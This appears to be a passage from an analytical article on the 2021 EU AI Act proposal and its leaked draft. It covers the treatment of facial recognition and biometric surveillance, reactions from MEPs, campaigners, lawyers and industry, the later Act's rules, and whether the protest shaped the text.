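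The proposal did not require a supermarket to get authorisation to use facial recognition. The system was high-risk, so its provider had to meet the technical requirements, but the provider could assess its own compliance if it fully applied harmonised standards. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Containing the canary in the AI coalmine* (2021), the supermarket did not have to tell customers about the system. If the system only followed shoppers around the store without identifying them, the high-risk rules did not appear to apply. In the institute's 2019 survey of the British public, only 7% approved of using facial recognition to follow shoppers.

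The proposal was therefore looser on shops, but the practical difference was smaller than it looks because the GDPR still applied. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that, without a proportionate national law allowing the practice, a company would need valid consent from everyone it scanned, which is practically impossible to get. Scanning customers would have been illegal for most supermarkets under either text.

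In the third case, the police take a recording of a demonstration a week later and run every face in it through a database of identity photographs. They would probably have needed authorisation under the leaked draft, assuming that Articles 42 and 43 applied to recordings. The proposal did not require authorisation, but the system had to meet the high-risk requirements, and two people had to confirm a match before the police acted on it. The French police already searched photographs in this way. In 2019 a man they had identified after a burglary in Lyon challenged the method in court and lost.

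In recital 18, the Commission said it treated live identification differently because it has immediate effects and leaves little time to check or correct a result. This is a good argument about mistaken arrests but a much weaker one about demonstrations. Someone who stays away from a demonstration for fear that the police will identify them has the same reason to stay away if the police look at the footage a week later. The Ada Lovelace Institute made a similar point about freedom of assembly.

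The Verge wrote that the leaked draft had a "much stricter" surveillance ban than the proposal. That is true for companies but not for the police, whom the leaked draft had largely exempted. The proposal no longer banned companies from tracking a population through phone data, so the change goes well beyond facial recognition. Alexandra Geese, a German Green MEP, suggested to The Verge that interior ministers had stepped in to stop the Commission's ban. They may well have resisted a full ban on facial recognition, but the proposal restricted their police forces more than the leaked draft had.

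### Whether the proposal sidestepped mass surveillance

The French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net argued in *AI Regulation* that earlier versions had aimed to ban AI systems for mass surveillance and that the final text "largely sidesteps the issue". It thought the exceptions to the ban on biometric identification were so broad that the ban was really an authorisation. It also objected to the distinction between live and later identification, which it said the security industry had long wanted, and asked what difference it makes whether the police apply mass facial recognition immediately or a few hours later.

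The workshop report argues instead that the ban was new and had real effects. Police use of biometric data already came under the Law Enforcement Directive, which allows it where "strictly necessary" and authorised by law. The directive leaves much to interpretation, and national courts had not read it as prohibiting facial recognition altogether. The proposal flatly prohibited some uses, such as identifying protesters live, and added an authorisation procedure that was new to EU law. The report concedes that one could derive part of the ban from the existing test of strict necessity. Microsoft's role as co-organiser is a reason for some caution, but EDRi, which wanted a far wider ban, also called the proposal a "small but significant step" in *New AI law proposal calls out harms of biometric mass surveillance* (2021).

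La Quadrature du Net was right that the Commission had dropped the wider subject of indiscriminate surveillance, but the group did not mention that the leaked ban had exempted the authorities it was most worried about. Its claim that the new ban was an authorisation overstated the law, because the police could do nothing until their own parliament or government had passed rules. The claim was more plausible as a prediction, since, as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius observed, even a narrow authorisation requires the police to install cameras and software that they can later use for something else.

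### The rule now in force

The AI Act keeps the ban on live police identification and narrows the exceptions. Under the current text, reprinted in *Prohibited AI Practices*, the police may search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, but no longer for potential victims of other crimes. A terrorist threat must be genuine and either present or foreseeable. For suspects, the crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, instead of three, and be listed in an annex to the Act. In every case the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are targeting.

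The procedure is also stricter. The police must assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. In an emergency they have 24 hours to request authorisation, and if the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. They may not base a decision that has adverse legal effects for someone on a match alone. National authorities must report each year how many authorisations were requested and the results, which partly addresses Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's complaint about secrecy.

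This ban still does not cover shops or stored footage. The GDPR continues to govern the supermarket's cameras, and the Act's rules on high-risk systems cover later police searches, many of which require authorisation under Article 26. However, Article 5 now prohibits anyone from building a facial recognition database by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV. This affects companies such as Clearview AI, whose tool several critics had cited as an example of what the proposal still allowed.

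The general ban on indiscriminate surveillance was never restored. The public-security exemption did not return in its old form either, but Article 2 of the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Intelligence agencies can rely on that exclusion, while police investigating ordinary crime cannot.

Member states may pass stricter laws on remote biometric identification. In Germany, Vogtschmidt, Bünger and other members of parliament from Die Linke have asked the Bundestag to act. Their paper, *Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme*, argues that the AI Act still lacks a clear ban and leaves room for more mass surveillance in public places.

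## How campaigners, lawmakers, lawyers and industry reacted

The clauses on surveillance and facial recognition caused most of the protest in the week between the leak and the proposal. Two groups of MEPs and a group of digital rights organisations wrote to the Commission about them. Lawyers were more interested in how the draft defined AI. Companies said almost nothing in public until the official text came out.

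### Demands made before the leak

Many of the critics had been campaigning for months before the leak. In an open letter of 12 January 2021, EDRi (2021) and other civil society groups asked the Commission for "red lines", meaning bans on some uses of AI. According to EDRi's *116 MEPs agree* (2021), 62 organisations backed the request. They wanted to ban biometric mass surveillance, by which campaigners mean scanning people's faces or bodies in public places without suspecting anyone specific. They also opposed systems that guess people's most sensitive characteristics, and wanted border authorities to stop using automated tools until the tools had been independently assessed.

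On 8 March, 116 MEPs wrote to von der Leyen in support of this letter, and Kolaja and Geese helped lead the effort. The MEPs also wanted binding rules for some uses of AI outside the high-risk category, according to Digital Watch's *MEPs call on the European Commission to prioritise human rights*. On 29 March, von der Leyen promised stronger measures. Three days later, in ARTICLE 19's *Open letter* (2021), a coalition of 51 organisations asked the justice commissioner, Didier Reynders, for a specific ban on biometric mass surveillance.

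### The MEPs' letters of 15 and 16 April

Patrick Breyer (2021), a German MEP from the Pirate Party, and 39 colleagues wrote to the Commission on 15 April, two days after the first reports of the leak. They welcomed the list of bans in principle but objected to nearly every detail of the surveillance clauses. They argued that no system could affect "all natural persons", the draft's wording, and wanted the ban to cover all untargeted surveillance, however many people it reached.

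The MEPs asked the Commission to delete the public-security exemption, because public security is the usual justification for mass surveillance laws, which courts had repeatedly struck down. They also feared that the exemption could weaken other EU laws, including those that the Court of Justice had interpreted as forbidding mass surveillance. They worried that Articles 42 and 43 could have the same effect, since an operator might treat an official authorisation as permission to do what the GDPR forbids. They wanted the regulation to state that it applied in addition to data protection law and did not replace it.

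According to the letter, a majority of citizens wanted a ban on biometric mass surveillance in public. *Commission proposal on AI good first step*, from Breyer's parliamentary group, Greens/EFA, cites a March 2021 YouGov survey of ten EU countries in which 55% opposed facial recognition in public spaces. That figure excludes respondents who took no position, so opponents may have been a minority of all respondents.

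Geese drafted the second letter, which dealt mainly with discrimination. Asher-Schapiro (2021) reported on 16 April, in *EU urged to ban 'discriminatory' AI tools that detect gender or sexuality*, that 33 other MEPs had signed it. The final number was 35, according to CADE's *Members of European Parliament and civil society groups call on Commission*. The signatories wanted a ban on remote biometric identification in public places, with no exceptions, and repeated the January letter's demand about border control almost word for word.

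They also wanted to ban systems that label people by gender, sexuality, race or disability, as Breyer's group had the day before. Such systems can do harm even when they are well intended. Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Asher-Schapiro about a scheme in Berlin that used face scans to offer women cheaper tickets on Equal Pay Day. The software classified people as women by their appearance, and Keyes said such technology fails for transgender or non-binary people.

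Reclaim Your Face counted 61 different MEPs across the two letters, while EDRi later put the number at 62. Depending on the count, 13 or 14 MEPs signed both letters, and the signatories together made up less than a tenth of the Parliament. They came from the Greens, the Left, the Socialists, the liberal Renew group and the far-right Identity & Democracy group. Reclaim Your Face mentions no one from the centre-right European People's Party, the largest group.

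Kolaja, who had signed the first letter, published his own criticism on 20 April in *Leaked Commission's plan on artificial intelligence*. He thought the public-security exemption was most dangerous in countries with weak courts, such as Hungary, whose government had persecuted journalists for questioning its handling of the pandemic. He also wanted an outside body to check every high-risk system, and gave the example of a Dutch system for predicting benefit and tax fraud, which had already been halted for violating human rights. He wanted companies to release their training code and data because no one can verify a company's documentation without them.

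### Campaigners' demands

EDRi (2021) and 14 of its members wrote to von der Leyen and Vestager in a letter that EDRi published on 20 April. They welcomed the fact that the Commission was willing to ban anything at all, and made five demands:

- **More bans.** The list should also include predictive policing, risk assessment in criminal justice, biometric mass surveillance, AI in border and migration control, and the recognition of sensitive characteristics.
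- **No broad exceptions.** Letting authorities use "prohibited" systems for a goal as wide as public security would legitimise those systems. Member states could also easily meet the conditions for facial recognition in Articles 42 and 43.
- **Enforcement by data protection authorities.** These authorities should get more money and expertise, instead of working alongside a new European board and whatever other bodies each country chose.
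- **A role for civil society.** Campaign groups and representatives of affected people should sit on the expert group that the draft planned, and rights and consumer groups should be able to bring collective claims, as they can under the GDPR.
- **A fuller database.** It should list every high-risk system in the private sector and every AI system in the public sector, whatever its risk. People affected by a system should be able to request details.

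Leufer told the BBC that one reason to treat the public sector more strictly is that people usually cannot choose whether to deal with a public authority's system.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which had contributed to the consultation on the white paper, objected to the regulation's whole structure. It told the BBC that dividing AI into high and low risk was "sloppy at best and dangerous at worst". It wanted several levels of risk, based on the danger to human rights, the rule of law and democracy. Kolaja made the same objection, citing the filters that platforms use to remove posts. These are less dangerous than a self-driving school bus, but they can silence a minority group if they misread how its members talk.

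This criticism was a little unfair, because the leaked draft also banned some practices and set lighter disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes. But it set no binding requirements for systems outside those categories, including content filters.

### Lawyers on the leaked draft

Robin Allen, a barrister at the AI Law Consultancy, told Tech Monitor that the regulation would be "as important as the GDPR" if the final proposal stayed close to the leaked draft. Herbert Swaniker of the law firm Clifford Chance expected it to require companies to fundamentally change how they design AI.

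Others criticised the definition of an AI system, which depended on a list of programming techniques in an annex. Tomasz Zalewski, a partner at Bird & Bird, said it seemed to be a definition used "not by lawyers but by marketing people". The Commission's expert group and the OECD had already written definitions that did not depend on particular technologies and so would not need constant updating. Dignum would also have preferred a definition based on what systems do, since a list of techniques might help companies get around the bans, for instance by calling their products "data science".

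### Industry's near silence

Very few companies or trade bodies commented publicly on the leak. The clearest company comment came from Peter van der Putten, a director at the software firm Pegasystems who also teaches AI at Leiden University. He told Verdict that even AI providers thought self-regulation was not enough, and that clear rules would make it easier to invest in trustworthy AI. Omer Tene of the International Association of Privacy Professionals, a professional body rather than an industry lobby, was more critical. He told Tech Monitor that the draft did little to support European innovation, and that no one had tested the idea of competing with the United States and China through regulation.

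Science|Business's report on the leak included the views of Google and Microsoft, but these came from the earlier debate over the 2020 white paper. Google had argued that existing rules and self-regulation would usually be enough, and Microsoft had asked the EU to rely on existing law "as much as possible".

The closest thing to a trade-body reaction came from DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies. On 20 April its director-general, Bonefeld-Dahl (2021), published *Seven questions to ask when looking at the EU's new AI regulation*, which referred to "all indications so far" but did not mention the leak. She asked whether the rules would include software, although the leaked definition of AI began with the word "software". She may not have wanted to acknowledge an unofficial text. She was concerned that safety checks designed for physical products take too long for software,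 which sometimes needs an urgent security update. She also worried about small companies, as did Geese, who told Tech Monitor that regulators might examine small companies in detail while leaving the large platforms alone.

Companies may have said little because the official text was only days away. They also had other ways to reach the Commission. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology firms, had submitted its recommendations on 31 March (CCIA, 2021).

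### How the proposal answered the demands

The Commission accepted few of the critics' demands in full, as the table shows.

| Demand | Result | In the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the public-security exemption | Met | The exemption is gone |
| Keep data protection law in force | Met | Existing law still applies to facial recognition |
| Ban biometric mass surveillance | Partly met | Ban only on live police use, with exceptions |
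| Grade the levels of risk | Partly met | Four levels |
| Put more systems in the database | Partly met | High-risk systems only |
| Ban all untargeted surveillance | Refused | The general surveillance ban is gone |
| Ban recognition of sensitive traits | Refused | Mainly disclosure duties |
| Ban predictive policing and AI at borders | Refused | Both count as high-risk |
| Check all high-risk systems externally | Refused | Most providers assess themselves |
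| Leave enforcement to data protection authorities | Refused | A new board and national authorities |
| Allow collective claims | Refused | No route for citizens to seek redress |
| Publish code and training data | Refused | No such duty |
| Define AI without a list of techniques | Refused | A shorter definition, still with a list |

Critics disagreed about data protection. La Quadrature du Net argued, in August 2021 or later, that the rules on biometric identification overrode existing law. *Facial Recognition in the Draft European AI Regulation* gives a more convincing reading. For live identification, the new rules did take precedence over the general police rules, but they added conditions to them, and the preamble stated that the regulation was not meant to provide a legal basis for processing personal data. Breyer and his colleagues had feared that police could use the regulation as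 a permit, but this meant they could not.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) classed AI systems as unacceptable, high, limited or minimal risk. Chatbots were limited-risk and spam filters were minimal-risk. The leaked draft had treated these systems in much the same way, so the Commission had mostly named existing categories. Content filters like those in Kolaja's example were still not high-risk.

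Leufer told The Verge on 21 April that the database was an unexpected and welcome addition, but the leaked draft already had one in Article 52. The improvement was that the proposal seemed to drop an exemption for the public sector's high-risk systems, which Tech Monitor had reported in the draft.

In May, Clifford Chance's *The future of AI regulation in Europe and its global impact* (2021) described the definition of AI as "scaled back". The Commission had removed long passages about autonomy and AI as a component of other products. But it kept the list of techniques and gave itself the power to update that list, the approach Zalewski had criticised.

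On labour law, the proposal was better than the leaked draft in one respect and worse in another. Valerio De Stefano, a labour law scholar, had commented on the draft on the Wolters Kluwer blog and updated his post on 21 April. He welcomed the proposal's explicit mention of self-employed and platform workers, since software can assign jobs to a courier and rate the work even if the courier is not legally an employee.

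De Stefano had already thought the draft's protection for human overseers was too weak, because it did not explicitly stop an employer from disciplining a personnel manager who overruled a recruitment program. The proposal dropped that protection. He also warned that the regulation could become a "ceiling" on protection instead of a "floor", overriding stricter national laws on monitoring workers, including those that require employers to involve trade unions first.

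### Reactions to the proposal

Campaigners were disappointed with the published proposal for largely the same reasons as with the leaked draft. Chander told The Verge on 21 April that it offered only "a veneer of fundamental rights protection", and called it "astounding" that companies could assess their own predictive policing systems. She had made the same complaint about the leaked draft. The next day, she wrote in Euronews (2021) that the ban on facial recognition did not apply to companies or most of government.

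Amnesty International's *EUROPE* (2021) said that the police could still use live facial recognition on people suspected of entering or living in a country irregularly. This was probably an overstatement, because the relevant offence in the EU's law on arrest warrants is helping others to enter or stay illegally.

Industry groups now spoke up. DIGITALEUROPE's *New AI rules must be streamlined for Europe* (2021) called the proposal "a good baseline" but warned of an excessive burden on small firms. It welcomed the new European board, which EDRi had opposed, and wanted industry to sit on it as an equal of public bodies. CCIA also cautiously welcomed the proposal and hoped the Commission would clarify the rules to avoid "unnecessary red tape".

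The harshest criticism came from Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank that large American technology companies indirectly fund. He told Kahn (2021), in *Europe proposes strict A.I. regulation*, that the law was "a damaging blow" to Europe's hopes of leading in AI, and he objected to "questionable definitions" in the ban on manipulative AI. But Kahn's article describes that ban in the leaked draft's wording and gives that draft's fines, so Mueller may have been criticising a definition the Commission had already narrowed.

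Some companies saw an advantage in the law. Andre Franca of CausaLens, a British start-up that makes AI whose reasoning people can follow, told Kahn that the rules could push others towards such systems. Franca also said that every firm in Silicon Valley would be asking whether to leave the European market.

### Von der Leyen's reply

Von der Leyen answered Breyer's letter on 10 May, nearly three weeks after the proposal came out. She distanced the Commission from the leaked document, then agreed that mass surveillance could discourage people from using their freedoms and that the unconditional use of remote biometric identification was especially intrusive. But she thought the technology could also help blind people, find missing children and stop an imminent terrorist attack.

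She wrote that the Commission did not intend to replace or weaken data protection law, which already prohibited biometric identification in principle. She described the proposed ban on live biometric identification by police, with three exceptions that would require both national legislation and specific authorisation. All remote biometric identification systems would count as high-risk and require an outside assessment before sale and two people to confirm each match. Systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits would be subject to disclosure duties, and would count as high-risk in areas such as employment, policing and border control. She ended by promising to work with Parliament.

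The reply directly addressed the MEPs' concern about data protection, but it did not mention surveillance by other means, such as tracking phones. Von der Leyen also made the outside assessment sound like a stricter requirement than it was, since a provider that fully applied harmonised standards could do the assessment itself.

Patrick Breyer responded in *Commission President Von der Leyen rejects critism of MEPs*. He pointed out that helping a blind person is not mass surveillance, so a ban would not have prevented it. He rejected the phrase "targeted search" because up to 99% of the results could be false. This can happen even with a fairly accurate system. If 100,000 people pass through a station, ten of them are wanted, and the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a hundred, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms and at most ten correct matches. Having two people check each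 match would prevent some wrongful stops, but the system would still have scanned everyone.

He also argued that thousands of people are wanted for serious crimes at any time, so the police could always find a reason to keep the cameras running. The proposal required limits in time and place, which would make this harder, but it did not rule out successive authorisations.

### Whether the protest changed the text

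MEPs and campaigners attacked the draft's public-security exemption and its permissive rules on facial recognition. Within a week, the Commission published a proposal that dropped the exemption and banned live police identification, with exceptions, so the protest seems, at first sight, to have worked. Coda Story writes that the leak "sparked" the critical reaction to the law, which would make the apparent effect even more sudden.

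The dates make this unlikely. Foo reported on 20 April that the late draft already allowed facial recognition only for purposes such as finding missing children, and required approval from a court or independent body. Breyer and his colleagues had written only five days earlier. In that time officials would have had to design a new ban, choose the exceptions and agree on them across several departments. EDRi published its letter on the same day as Foo's report, almost certainly too late to influence the draft.

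The removal of the exemption is the change most likely to have resulted from the leak, since outsiders could hardly have asked the Commission to delete a paragraph they had not seen. But the new ban applied specifically to the police, who could nearly always have used the exemption by claiming to protect public security. Once the Commission had chosen this approach, it had to remove or rewrite the exemption to keep the ban from being pointless.

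The Commission also refused some demands. The January letter and both April letters opposed systems that infer sensitive characteristics, but the leaked draft did not ban them. The MEPs protested within days, and the proposal still did not ban them. The Commission also dropped the general ban on surveillance and the protection for human overseers, which none of the letters had called for, so at least some of the rewriting had other causes.

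Pressure before the leak better explains the new ban on live police identification. Von der Leyen's promise of 29 March was a reply to the 116 MEPs, who supported the January letter. But France, Finland, the Czech Republic and Denmark had told the Commission during the white paper consultation that police use of facial recognition was justified under strict conditions, according to *Facial Recognition in the Draft European AI Regulation*. A ban with exceptions that each country could adopt or reject looks like a compromise between these governments and the campaigners. La Quadrature du Net also blamed lobbying by the security industry, but gave no evidence of specific contacts with the Commission.
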